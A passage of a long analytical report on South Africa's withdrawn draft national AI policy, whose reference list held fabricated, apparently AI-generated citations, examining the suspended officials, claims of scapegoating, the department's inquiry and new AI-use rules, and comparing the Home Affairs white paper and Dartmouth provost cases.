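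A failure to verify does not have this weakness. Looking up each article would have exposed the false entries whether they came from Chile, a translation or ChatGPT. News24's reporters found them without knowing how officials had prepared the draft.

The extent of the harm is also debatable. The department lost credibility, had to withdraw the draft, and then expected to wait until January 2027 to publish a new one. The false references may also have affected the policy's content, but this is less clear. Malatsi told MPs that much of the substance had not been widely contested before the false references were discovered, and the department asked the panel to recommend credible sources to replace them. The request makes sense only if real evidence exists for at least some of the claims. If the panel found none, the false references would have hidden a lack of support for parts of the policy,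 which is more serious than a defective bibliography.

On the public evidence, failure to verify the references is the better basis for a charge, though the department emphasized disclosure more at the hearing. Such a charge requires no special rule about AI and does not depend on where the references came from. To make it against these two officials, the department would have to show that checking the references was their job.

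## The two officials named by Rapport

The names that circulated after the suspensions came from the Afrikaans newspaper Rapport. Citing senior government sources, it reported that the investigation was focused on Dumisani Sondlo, the department's head of AI policy, and Mlindi Mashologu, its deputy director-general for digital society and economy. The department has not publicly confirmed either name.

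### What Rapport reported

MyBroadband summarised the report in English on Sunday 3 May 2026, writing that the two men reportedly had until Wednesday 29 April to explain how made-up sources got into the reference list. The department announced the suspensions the next day. If Rapport's sources were right about the deadline, the department may have suspended the same two people it had asked for an explanation. MyBroadband did not say who set the deadline or whether either man met it.

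The deadline is also the most useful detail for judging the sources, because it suggests that they knew something about the internal inquiry. The department had already announced that it had suspended two officials, so anyone could have guessed the names by picking the two people most visibly associated with the policy. A guess would not normally include a date for written or oral explanations. However, nobody has confirmed the deadline on the record.

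The sources were unnamed, so readers cannot weigh their motives. MyBroadband pointed out that both men joined the department before Malatsi became minister in July 2024. A source who wanted to protect him therefore had a reason to direct attention to officials he had inherited. But a source without that motive might have given the same names, because the two men had led the public work on the policy.

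The web address of Rapport's article includes the words "twee gesoute amptenare geskors", Afrikaans for "two seasoned officials suspended". "Seasoned" describes particular people, so Rapport probably believed the men it named were the suspended officials. MyBroadband wrote that it was unclear whether they were. It had asked both men and the department for comment and had received no immediate answer.

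### Sondlo's public role

Sondlo has worked at the department since 2012, according to MyBroadband. In February 2025 he gave the opening keynote at an AI conference in Johannesburg, on the framework that preceded the draft policy. He told the audience that politicians would not dictate the policy and that the department had taken its questions directly to stakeholders. He was acting director for information society evaluation and impact assessment at the time, according to Tredger (2025) in *SA's National AI Policy framework under construction but promises much*.

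Later that year he spoke at GovTech 2025, a government technology conference, after a late change to the programme. Daily Maverick's *SA's draft AI policy drives ubuntu into the algorithm* (2025) calls him the department's AI policy lead. He said the policy would not lead to legislation and that each sector would instead choose from a menu of governance options. He described developing it as "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough".

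After the draft was withdrawn, Schutters quoted Sondlo's remark again in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* and added that the admission had apparently not led to introspection. In the original article, however, the remark helps to explain why the department preferred flexible guidance to a law. Sondlo made it about six months before the draft was published, and he was not admitting anything about the references or how officials had used AI.

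### Mashologu's public role

Mashologu has been a deputy director-general since 2020. The title slide of *Artificial Intelligence Fertilizing the Agricultural Sector* (Mashologu, 2025), a talk given on 18 September 2025, lists Mashologu as "Lead on the Development of the National AI Policy". According to another slide, the policy would go to the next Cabinet meeting and then, "hopefully", to the Government Gazette for 60 days of public comment.

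Cabinet approved the draft the following March, so the department seems to have had a version it considered nearly ready about six months earlier. That was ample time to check 67 references. But officials may have changed the text in those months, and no public account gives a date for the ChatGPT edit.

On 24 February 2026, Mashologu briefed the portfolio committee that would question Malatsi three months later. *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Mashologu told MPs the AI policy had the agreement of all five government clusters, the groups of departments that consider a policy before Cabinet does, to go forward. Some MPs wanted the department to finish the policy before its target of the 2027/28 financial year, and Mashologu said he would try to speed it up.

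He also told them that the 2024 framework had compared AI strategies from several countries, including Chile. The Chilean document that Jordan-Dyani described in May may have been that country's national strategy or a paper about it. Mashologu had said openly that the department's method included using foreign material, so it would not have been unusual for officials to have a Chilean document. His statement does not show who translated the document or whether anyone copied references from it.

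ITWeb's *What the National AI Policy will mean for business* (2025) listed Mashologu as a keynote speaker on the policy for 22 April 2026, two days before Article One's letter about problems with the draft. The article gives his branch an older-sounding name, "ICT Information Society and Capacity Development". Sondlo's title in early 2025 was worded similarly, which suggests that he worked in Mashologu's branch, though neither article says so.

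Journalists described Sondlo as the policy's lead, and Mashologu's slides gave him much the same title. Neither description shows who compiled the reference list or who was supposed to check it.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence that he led the policy is much stronger than the evidence that he was suspended, and the evidence that he invented the references is much weaker still.

| Claim | Sondlo | Mashologu |
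|---|---|---|
| He worked on the policy | Strong: public talks and press reports from 2025 | Strong: his own slides and his briefing to MPs |
| The investigation focused on him | Rapport's unnamed sources; not confirmed | Rapport's unnamed sources; not confirmed |
| The department suspended him | Rapport's apparent headline; not confirmed | Rapport's apparent headline; not confirmed |
| A disciplinary hearing found him guilty | No public evidence | No public evidence |

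The department confirmed the investigation and the two suspensions but did not connect either man to them. Moonstone reported after the hearing on 26 May that the department had still not named the suspended officials.

For the same reason, nobody can fairly attribute the ChatGPT acknowledgement to Sondlo or Mashologu unless the department or the two men confirm that they were the officials Jordan-Dyani meant.

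Mashologu presented the policy to the committee in February, but in Moonstone's account of the May hearing, Jeanette Morwane, then an acting chief director, explained the plan to repair it. Mashologu may be absent from that account because he was suspended, because anyone who had led the draft was kept away from the briefing, or because he attended without speaking. This circumstantial evidence is too weak to support a claim that the department suspended him.

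If Rapport identified the right people, the two cases might follow different procedures. As a deputy director-general, Mashologu would fall under chapter 7 of the *SMS Handbook*. Sondlo's position is less clear. He was an acting director in February 2025, but that does not show his permanent rank then or his rank in April 2026.

Neither man appears to have responded publicly to Rapport's report. On the weekend Malatsi withdrew the draft, Schutters noticed that Sondlo had written on LinkedIn of having "gained massively-irreplaceable experience in this process" and had promoted his new book on leadership. Schutters acknowledged that the timing might be a coincidence. The posts came a week before MyBroadband's article, so they cannot be a reply to the allegation. We can infer little from the two men's silence since then, because anyone facing a possible disciplinary hearing has good reason to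 save his defence for it.

### The June list of deputy directors-general

The department's June list of deputy directors-general included Mashologu, but a suspended official keeps his post, so the list does not show whether he was at work. The list came with an announcement, which Mzekandaba reported, that Malatsi had filled three vacancies, one of them with Morwane. The appointments gave the department a full set of permanent deputy directors-general for the first time since its creation in 2020.

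The list does suggest that Mashologu had not resigned, moved to another post or been dismissed by early June. But it is little evidence of how the disciplinary process was going, because two weeks earlier the department was still expecting hearings to begin.

There is no equivalent evidence for Sondlo. He was not a deputy director-general, so his absence from the list means nothing.

### Whether the department should have named them

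One argument for naming the suspended officials is that they are probably senior. Officials who present a national policy at conferences and in Parliament can reasonably expect public questions when it fails. The public would have a stronger interest in knowing their names if they held such posts than if they were junior researchers.

In the ANC's *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the party's study group on communications called on Malatsi to tell Parliament "which officials were responsible for the drafting and quality assurance" of the draft policy. MyBroadband described this as a demand that he name them. The ANC issued the statement on 28 April, two days before the suspensions, so the group was asking who had done the work, not whom the department had suspended.

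Malatsi could have answered that question by saying who drafted, checked and approved the text, without identifying anyone as a suspect. MPs would then have known where the process failed, but the press would probably have treated everyone he listed as a suspect. The department has 307 staff, according to budget documents cited by Mzekandaba, and only a few of them can have worked closely on AI policy.

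While the department withholds the suspended officials' names, suspicion can fall on any of the few people who worked on the draft, including those who had nothing to do with the references. If Rapport named the wrong men, the department could have helped them by saying so. But if it cleared people by name each time a newspaper guessed wrongly, it would eventually reveal the suspended officials by elimination.

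Jordan-Dyani gave MPs reasons for the department's silence that included fairness, public service rules and labour law. Fairness is the most persuasive of these, because she is not reported to have cited any rule that prohibits naming a suspended official. If the department had named an official in May and cleared them in July, online searches for their name would probably still have linked them to the scandal.

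That argument is strongest before a hearing, so the department's silence in May was easier to justify than silence after a guilty finding would be. If a chairperson found a senior official guilty of misconduct over a national policy, the public would have a good claim to know the official's name and the sanction.

### What the Press Code asks of such reports

A newspaper does not have to follow a department's decision to withhold names, but it has its own duties to the people it identifies. The Press Council of South Africa's *Press Code* (2024) requires journalists at the Council's member publications to avoid anonymous sources "unless there is no other way to deal with a story" and to take care to corroborate what those sources tell them.

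Rapport could reasonably argue that it had no other way to report who was under investigation, since the department would not say. It is harder to judge whether Rapport corroborated the names. MyBroadband mentions "sources" in the plural, but two people in government can repeat the same rumour. The code also requires journalists to protect confidential sources, so readers cannot easily check how independent those sources were.

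Under the code, journalists must also present allegations clearly as allegations and say when a report rests on limited information. Where practicable, they must seek the views of the people they criticise before publication and give them reasonable time to answer. A report may damage someone's reputation only if it is in the public interest and meets one of several further conditions. These include that the facts are true or substantially true, or that publication was reasonable because the journalists had followed acceptable principles. A report that later proves wrong therefore does not necessarily breach the code.

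MyBroadband's article meets much of this standard. It attributes the names to Rapport, warns that they may not belong to the suspended officials, and notes that its questions went unanswered. Its opening sentence is less careful, describing "two men under investigation for using AI-hallucinated references" and applying "reportedly" only to their being seasoned officials, although the unconfirmed claim was that these two men were under investigation. The article appeared shortly after ten on a Sunday morning and does not say how long the men had been given to respond.

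The code also expects publications to supplement a report based on limited information once they learn more. If the department cleared either man, or confirmed that it had suspended someone else, the outlets that named him would need to report that.

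## Whether responsibility extended beyond the two officials

The officials who wrote the draft policy, the managers who supervised and checked their work, the director-general, the minister and Cabinet all had some responsibility for it before its publication. As far as the public knows, the department suspended only two people. At the hearing on 26 May, MPs asked whether the actions of those two could fully explain what had happened.

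### Who handled the draft

Drafters are responsible for the accuracy of what they write, including whether the works they cite exist. Their managers have to make sure someone checks it. A director-general is responsible for ensuring that the department has a checking procedure that works, though she would not normally read a reference list line by line. The minister decides what the policy should say, takes it to Cabinet and answers to Parliament for the result. Cabinet decides whether to put the proposal to the public.

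The department has disclosed little about what the drafters and their managers did. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the two suspended officials had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used in editing, but the department has not said who reviewed the text after them or what they looked at. Malatsi told the SABC that the document had gone through multiple institutional processes, which had completely "missed" the problem (Mzekandaba, 2026, *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy*).

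Other departments also considered the draft. In February 2026 the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the draft had passed the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, under which departments set out the likely costs, benefits and risks of a proposed policy, and that all the clusters of directors-general had agreed to it. The firm reasonably thought this suggested that the policy was "ready for public scrutiny", but neither step is mainly a test of whether the cited articles exist. The false references may also have entered the draft after February, in which case the reviewers in other departments could not have found them.

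At the GovTech conference in September 2026, Malatsi said that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback since the first draft, Schutters reported. His office had apparently commented on several versions, so he had more contact with the text than a minister who only signs the final document. Daily Maverick (2026) had pointed out in April that his signature was on the Gazette entry, whoever was responsible for the quality checks.

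Cabinet saw the draft last. When Ntshavheni announced Cabinet's approval on 2 April, she spoke about the policy's aims and its six "core pillars", according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026). Cabinet meets in private, so the public cannot tell whether any minister asked about the evidence, but it is unlikely that any of them looked up the articles.

| Level | Known role before publication | What followed |
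|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Wrote and edited the text | Two officials suspended, but their roles in the work not disclosed |
| Managers who supervised and checked | Not disclosed | Unclear whether either suspended official was one of them |
| Director-general | Headed the department; her own part in reviewing the draft not disclosed | Put in charge of the investigation |
| Minister | Gave feedback on drafts; published the policy in his name | Accepted blame for weak oversight; still minister in September |
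| Cabinet | Approved the draft for public comment | Approved its withdrawal |

### The scapegoating argument

The argument that the two officials were scapegoats runs as follows:

1. The draft went through several stages of drafting, review and approval.
2. Nobody involved in those stages caught the false references, although outsiders found them about two weeks after publication.
3. When every stage misses the same fault, the system of checks is probably missing or broken, and providing that system is a job for managers and political leaders.
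4. The department suspended only two people.
5. The two are therefore carrying blame that belongs partly to others.

Malatsi has conceded most of the facts in this argument, including the number of stages and the lack of a working system. The argument is weaker where it infers shared blame from the number of reviewers. Somebody who puts a non-existent article in a reference list has done something different from a minister who assumes that the list is sound. Reviewers at each stage may also have assumed, not unreasonably, that the people before them had checked the details, but somebody in the department still had to make sure that the first check took place.

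The department could also have suspended more people later, since ITWeb reported in May that it was still investigating. The two suspended officials may have been senior. Rapport's unnamed sources said the investigation focused on a deputy director-general and the head of AI policy, though the department has not confirmed this. If the sources were right and these were the men suspended, the consequences reached the level directly below Jordan-Dyani.

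The two officials could be guilty of misconduct and still be scapegoats if others who were also responsible escaped discipline. A disciplinary hearing would therefore not settle whether they were scapegoats, although they could raise the issue there. Under South African labour law, employers should apply discipline consistently, so the officials could argue against a heavy sanction if a colleague or manager with the same duty had skipped the same check and kept working.

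### Who made the argument

ITWeb reported that MPs at the May hearing were worried about the two officials becoming scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight. Neither ITWeb nor Moonstone attributes this concern to a particular MP. Moonstone reported that members repeatedly asked whether a failure on this scale pointed to weak systems as well as individual conduct. Two MPs asked questions that concerned the system. Subrathie of the ANC asked about human oversight of AI, and Nchabeleng of the uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party asked for the department's guidelines.

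Sangoni, the committee's chair, had used the word "scapegoat" a month earlier, before the department had suspended anyone. In a social media post quoted by Tembo in *Minister Solly Malatsi's withdrawal of draft national AI policy*, she urged Malatsi to withdraw the draft and "stop looking for a scapegoat (or should we say a scape-bot?)". She wanted him to republish it only once he had a product he could "take full ownership of". Dean Macpherson, another minister from the Democratic Alliance (DA), which governs with Sangoni's party, accused her of grandstanding. She answered that DA ministers were the "very epitome of populism" and should prepare their defence of Malatsi.

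On 28 April the ANC's study group criticised the minister and the department's top officials. It said that the false citations had passed "unchecked, through multiple layers of departmental review", and described a failure of accountability "at the highest levels of departmental leadership". Among other demands, it called for a full account of the internal review process, which was sensible because the fairness of the suspensions depends on who reviewed the draft. The heading of the ANC statement refers to "Minister Malatsi's use of artificial intelligence" in drafting the policy, but there is no public evidence that Malatsi used an AI tool on it himself.

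MyBroadband pointed out that the ANC's members of Cabinet had also approved the draft. The study group did not mention this approval in its statement. It said it had been at an advanced stage of planning its own public participation process on the draft, but did not claim to have noticed anything wrong with the references.

The ANC could fairly answer that Cabinet ministers have to rely on the department that brings them a policy, but Malatsi could say much the same about relying on his officials. His position still differs from that of his Cabinet colleagues because he is the department's political head and his office had been commenting on the text since the first draft.

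The opposition MK Party made the broadest criticism. It said a national policy passes through "officials, advisors, legal teams, senior management" before it reaches the minister's desk, and called it "damning" that nobody in the chain had identified the fabricated references. It also objected to Malatsi's explanation that AI had probably generated them, which it thought blamed the tool instead of the people using it. "Technology does not remove responsibility; it demands more of it," the party said. The party was describing how policies normally move through government, so its statement is not evidence that a legal team or an adviser read this particular draft.

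### How Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani replied

Malatsi's account changed in emphasis over five months. In April he presented himself partly as a victim. "There's a feeling of being misled," he told the radio station 702 (Goba, 2026, *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*). He suggested that the department had wrongly assumed the contributors would act with professional integrity. But he conceded that vigilance had been "insufficient", and he told the SABC that as the executive authority he took responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight".

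"Misled" is a strong word if it means that somebody gave Malatsi a false assurance, and he has not said publicly who did so or what they told him. In a weaker sense, the false references misled him and everyone else who read the draft, even if the person who supplied them believed they were real.

In May he told the committee that nobody had alerted the ministry to the use of AI or to unverified references, and he accepted that failing to check each reference was an oversight "from my end". He described the problem as "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and said "we found ourselves vulnerable" without internal systems for verification.

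By acknowledging the absence of checks, the minister conceded much of the argument that the two officials were scapegoats. If the system was as much to blame as the people, suspending two people addresses at most half of the problem. The officials could also cite the minister's statement in their defence. It does not clear them, though, because a department without a verification system relies even more on its drafters to get the references right.

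In September Malatsi stressed that his office had given robust feedback but also said that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", as Whitehead reported. These remarks suggest that the ministry read the policy's proposals critically but took its sources on trust. A minister can reasonably leave the checking of a bibliography to others, but sending a national policy to Cabinet without asking whether anyone had checked its sources is harder to excuse.

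Malatsi accepted responsibility but has faced no reported formal consequence, while the two officials faced a disciplinary process that could end in dismissal. This is partly because the public service's disciplinary code does not cover ministers. Under the Constitution, ministers answer to Parliament, and the president can dismiss them. Parliament's main tool was therefore the questioning on 26 May, after which MPs complained that the department had told them too little about what had happened.

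Jordan-Dyani rejected the scapegoating charge, telling the committee that the department did not want to "see it as a scapegoating" and that the most important thing was to instil accountability. She was describing the department's intention, but MPs were worried about the effect, and two officials can end up with most of the blame even if nobody planned it. The department could have answered the concern better by listing each stage of review and the office responsible for it, as the ANC had asked in April. It could have done so without naming the suspended officials. Neither Moonstone nor ITWeb reports that it gave MPs such a list.

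### The director-general's inquiry into her own department

Malatsi emphasised in his letter to Sangoni holding the department's officials to the highest ethical and professional standards (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). He gave the investigation to Jordan-Dyani, whose own department had drafted the policy.

There are good reasons for giving her the job. The disciplinary rules make the head of a department the employer of its staff, so she would have had to decide whether to suspend or charge the two officials anyway. She could order staff to hand over drafts and emails, and an outsider would have needed more time to find out how the policy was written. Chairpersons would hear the officials' cases, so she did not have to judge them herself.

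Malatsi told MPs that the department "fell short" on internal processes for verifying AI-assisted work. The director-general runs those processes, so the inquiry could lead back to her. An investigating officer from her department would then have to tell her that she, or managers close to her, had failed to provide a basic check. It is not publicly known whether the officer came from inside or outside the department.

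Independent chairpersons solve only part of this problem, because they can decide only the cases the department brings. If it charges two drafters and no managers, no chairperson will rule on what the managers did. Jordan-Dyani could not credibly investigate the minister's part either, since she answers to him.

The Public Service Commission, which the Constitution makes independent of government, can investigate how departments are run, so it could have examined the whole chain of responsibility for the draft. Neither the ANC's three demands nor the MK Party's statement, as Tembo quotes it, called for an outside investigator.

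Her inquiry could still be credible on how the false references got into the draft, because the evidence is mostly in documents and the officials could challenge it at a hearing. It is much less credible on why nobody checked the references, because she has an interest in the answer. Publishing the investigating officer's findings, with the officials' names removed, would let others judge whether the inquiry had examined anyone senior to the drafters.

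### New rules on the use of AI

The department told MPs in May that it had already started work on its systems. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports Jordan-Dyani as saying that the department was enforcing an internal framework on responsible AI use, which had been through its governance structures. This fits The Citizen's account better than Moonstone's, in which the framework was still in development. Both accounts could be right if the department had approved a general policy and was still working out the procedures, but none of the three outlets sets out the rules.

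The department promised to formalise its expectations on disclosure, validation and accountability. Malatsi told MPs that there "must be internal guardrails" as well, because people may not disclose their use of AI. Jordan-Dyani wanted stronger ways to verify and authenticate work produced with AI.

If by authentication she meant software that tries to detect AI-written text, it would be a poor safeguard, because a chatbot can cite real articles and a person can copy a false reference from another document. A more useful rule would require someone other than the drafter to open every cited source and sign for it. Checking 67 references this way would take perhaps a few days. The accounts of the hearing do not show whether the department adopted such a rule.

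After the withdrawal, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) published a list of priorities: disclosure of AI use in policymaking, verification of AI output, documentation of information sources, independent expert review and clear accountability. Measured against this list, the department's plans cover disclosure and verification, at least in outline, but cover documentation less fully. A record of where each reference came from would have made the present investigation much shorter.

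ASSAf says that researchers, policymakers and institutions share responsibility for the quality of evidence. But Jordan-Dyani spoke of clearer accountability for anyone who puts AI output into official work, which mostly means drafters. Such a rule would make it easier to discipline an official who fails to check a chatbot's answer, but it would do little about a manager who approves the document without asking whether the answer was checked.

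The department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for the rest of the state. Jordan-Dyani said this should give officials a more consistent understanding of when they may use AI, which checks apply and who is ultimately responsible. The guidance on responsibility could fill the gap if it covers supervisors. Statewide guidance would also be more useful than an internal DCDT policy, since other departments publish policies with reference lists.

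### The expert panel and the redraft

Malatsi appointed seven outside experts in May to advise on the new draft. Benjamin Rosman, who heads an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. The other members are the AI researcher Vukosi Marivate, the digital policy scholar Alison Gillwald, the lawyers Heather Irvine and Lufuno Tshikalange, Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission, and the cybersecurity specialist Jabu Mtsweni. The members are unpaid, though their logistical costs are covered, and they had to declare conflicts of interest.

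The panel assesses the withdrawn draft and its evidence, identifies sections to change or remove, and recommends verified sources to replace the false ones. The department still writes the policy, and the minister decides which recommendations to accept. At the end of the drafting, the panel gives a final opinion on whether the text reflects its advice and whether any serious concerns remain. This opinion will be most useful if the government publishes it, because otherwise the public will not know whether the department overruled its experts.

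MPs asked how Malatsi had chosen the members and why he preferred a small panel to a large colloquium. They also asked whether bringing in outsiders was an admission that government did not have the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi replied, according to Moonstone. He hoped that officials would learn from working with the panel.

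His answer is candid, but it explains weaknesses in the policy's content better than it explains the false references, because checking whether a journal published an article requires no expertise in AI. The panel can make the new draft more reliable, but its mandate does not include reviewing how the department handled the old one. The mandate also covers only this policy, so the reliability of the department's other documents will depend on the new internal rules.

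In May the department planned to finish the panel's work by October, take the draft to Cabinet in November and December, and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October the deadline for taking the new draft to Cabinet had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

The committee was no more successful when it asked about progress in November. *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them on it. At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). Such a law would be a change of direction, because Sondlo had said in 2025 that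 the policy would not lead to legislation.

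## Comparable cases at Home Affairs and Dartmouth College

Two other institutions dealt with undisclosed or careless AI use in 2026, and both relied more on people outside their own management than the DCDT did. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs hired law firms. Dartmouth College in the United States asked a committee to report on its provost, the official in charge of academic affairs, and published the result.

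### The Home Affairs white paper

On 30 April, the day of the DCDT suspensions, Home Affairs announced that it was suspending two senior officials over the reference list in its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection, a statement of government policy. Moyo's *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI ‘hallucinations’* (2026) lists its main changes, including a points framework for citizenship and limits on asylum claims by people who had passed through another safe country. TechCentral reported that Cabinet had approved the white paper on 3 April.

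News24, which had exposed the DCDT's references the week before, also alerted Home Affairs. According to Bettencourt's *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research*, News24's reporters found that 102 of the 148 references were "completely fake". Briefly News gives the same count but says only that the references were not verifiable or traceable. The weaker wording is safer because the faults varied. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) explains that some works could not be found, some links led to pages that do not exist, and other entries gave the title of a real work with the wrong author and date.

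The 102 references make up about 69% of the list, compared with at least 9% in the DCDT's draft. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the DCDT's counts only works that apparently do not exist. But even if a third of the 102 were real works with garbled details, nearly half of the Home Affairs list would be fictitious.

### Why Home Affairs kept the policy

The DCDT withdrew its whole draft, while Home Affairs withdrew only the reference list. Home Affairs said in its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI “hallucinations”*, that somebody seemed to have generated the references and attached them afterwards, because the body of the paper does not cite them. It argued that the policy came from consultation with the public and other departments, and that the false references did not materially affect it.

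This argument is reasonable as a description of the government's policy, since Cabinet can decide to restrict asylum claims with or without a supporting bibliography, and removing the list does not change that decision. It is a poor argument about whether the policy is well founded. If the text cites none of the 148 references, readers cannot tell from them what evidence the drafters used for any particular claim.

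The department's explanation also makes the conduct look worse in one respect. Adding 148 references to a finished text misrepresents the research behind it, even if all the cited works exist, unless the drafters had used them.

After an "initial internal review", Home Affairs said that the references did not affect the substance of its paper. The outside investigation had not yet established how they got there. The DCDT had at first said the same about its own policy, but Malatsi abandoned that position within days. Home Affairs had more to lose by withdrawing its paper because it had already been through public consultation, while the DCDT was still collecting comments on a draft.

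### The law firms and the document review

Home Affairs suspended a chief director in the responsible unit that Thursday afternoon and said that on Monday it would suspend a director involved in the drafting. Friday was a public holiday, so Monday was the next working day. Both suspensions were precautionary.

The department did not name the officials, but it gave their ranks and linked each to the work. That is more than the DCDT disclosed, and it helps show whether junior staff were taking the blame for their managers. It also makes the officials easier to identify, since a unit may have only one chief director.

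Directors and chief directors both fall under chapter 7 of the *SMS Handbook*, so the department had 60 days to hold a hearing for each official. The deadline was 29 June for the chief director and, if the director's suspension took effect as planned, 3 July for the director.

One law firm was to manage the disciplinary process. Chapter 7 normally bars lawyers from representing either side at a hearing, but the firm could gather evidence and prepare charges, and the department could appoint an outside lawyer as chairperson. The firm had no part in writing the white paper, so it had less reason than a Home Affairs manager to protect the department's officials. But the department was its client, and the statement does not say whether the firm could investigate anyone more senior than the chief director.

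The other firm was to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, which Home Affairs described as the date when the first large language model became available to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that day. People could use such models earlier, but few officials are likely to have done so, so the date is a sensible place to start.

The review is the most useful thing Home Affairs did differently, as the DCDT announced no similar check of its older documents. If the firm found false references in many papers by different authors, that would suggest a common practice that managers had missed or tolerated, and would help the two suspended officials argue for a lighter sanction. Using separate firms was therefore wise, because a firm building a case against two people might be slow to look for evidence that helps them. But the officials would benefit only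 if they saw the results before their hearings, and reviewing almost three and a half years of documents could easily take longer than 60 days.

### The outcome at Home Affairs

Neither the department nor the press appears to have reported the result of the disciplinary cases or the document review by early December 2026.

Home Affairs announced four dismissals for serious misconduct on 30 November. SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026) does not mention the white paper or AI, and describes the dismissals as part of a wider crackdown on corruption and misconduct. The dismissals followed disciplinary appeals. Chapter 7 gives senior managers no internal appeal, so the four probably ranked below director and were probably not the two officials suspended in April. Five others received written warnings, but the announcement does not give their ranks or offences.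 The department's total of 102 dismissals in the crackdown matches the number of faulty references only by coincidence.

Home Affairs said more than the DCDT at the start, but it has published no more about the outcome, even though outside lawyers were involved.

### The inquiry at Dartmouth

Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist, became Dartmouth's provost in July 2025. In August 2026 the news outlet Semafor ran newspaper opinion columns through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Pangram flagged Schnell's *Washington Post* column about students cheating with AI. The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then tested more of his work for *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026). Schnell told the paper that AI had made his writing more efficient but was no substitute for his own judgement or authorship. The reporters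 ran that statement through a detector, which classed it as AI-written. Schnell replied that he had drafted it himself and used AI to help with the language, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed a five-member committee on 25 September. A former provost chaired it, and the other members were three professors at the college and a trustee who teaches at Stanford. Beilock asked them to examine how Schnell had used AI, whether he had been honest about that use, whether he had met his publishers' rules, and whether he had broken Dartmouth policy. They reported 32 days later, in Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026).

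The committee did not use Pangram or any other AI tool. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since his appointment, too many to examine in the time available, so the committee concentrated on those where it could check that the publisher prohibited AI use or required disclosure, that a record showed what Schnell had done, and that his disclosure was missing or incomplete. This limited the scope of the findings, but readers could follow the evidence for each one.

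The best-documented example is an article on chemical kinetics in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*. Logs from Schnell's college account with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, showed that he had used it to edit the manuscript substantially, fix computer code and produce figures after reviewers asked for major revisions. The publisher required authors to disclose such use, but Schnell had not. He told Beilock that he had relied on instructions from before 2025, which he said did not ask for disclosure. The committee checked the older policies and found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When Schnell wrote to the journal in October to correct the record, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude.

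The committee also found that he had broken the *Washington Post*'s policy, had not been forthcoming, and had fallen short of three Dartmouth codes of conduct. But it was not a disciplinary body. It said it had not followed the procedures for complaints under those codes and was not recommending any punishment.

On 28 October, Beilock published the report and announced in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that Schnell had resigned and was leaving the college. She called this "his decision", but he was under heavy pressure. Palmer (2026) reported in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* that faculty leaders were due to hold a no-confidence vote less than two weeks later.

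### Whether Dartmouth treated Schnell fairly

Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, calls Schnell a scapegoat. She argues that he used AI much as other writers use a copy editor, and that nothing in the public record suggests it supplied his scientific expertise or judgement. She is right that the committee did not, in its main findings, accuse him of letting AI do his research. But according to the logs, Schnell went beyond copy-editing by asking Claude to assess the paper as an expert reviewer would and to look for scientific problems in it. The journal required disclosure of this kind of help regardless of whose ideas the paper contained.

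Other critics told The College Fix that Dartmouth lacked clear rules on AI (*Provost resigned after probe over AI use*, 2026). This objection is stronger against the findings under the college's own codes, which set general standards of honesty and professionalism, than against the findings about publishers, because an author who submits an article can be expected to read the journal's instructions.

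Neither criticism addresses the procedure's failure to test the findings at a hearing before they became public, naming Schnell. The committee itself called its fact-finding "limited". Schnell was partly responsible, because he did not hand over logs from his personal AI accounts or meet the committee when it asked. He might have had good reasons, such as legal advice, but he has not given any publicly.

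### How the three inquiries compare

| | DCDT | Home Affairs | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | An investigating officer, in an inquiry led by the director-general | An outside law firm, after an initial internal review | A committee appointed by the president |
| Written rule | No specific AI rule cited in public | No specific AI rule cited in public | Publishers' AI policies and three college codes |
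| What it published | A short statement and answers to MPs | A statement giving the officials' ranks | A report with findings, evidence and limits |
| What followed for those concerned | Two suspensions; no outcome reported | Two suspensions announced; no outcome reported | Resignation, without a disciplinary hearing |

Dartmouth's inquiry was by far the most informative, mainly because the committee had written rules to apply and could compare what the journal required with what Schnell had disclosed. Home Affairs promised to introduce AI checks and declarations "moving forward", which suggests that it had not required them before. The DCDT probably had not required them either.

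The South African officials have better procedural protection than Schnell, who had a chance to answer questions but no disciplinary hearing. A department could complete the hearings first and then publish a report like Dartmouth's without the officials' names. The report could quote the request that produced a false reference without saying who typed it.

The chat logs in the Dartmouth case were limited as evidence because the committee could read those from Schnell's college account but not those from his personal accounts. If somebody at the DCDT edited the draft policy with a private ChatGPT account, the department would probably face the same problem. It has not said what kind of account was involved.

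### Where the comparison fails

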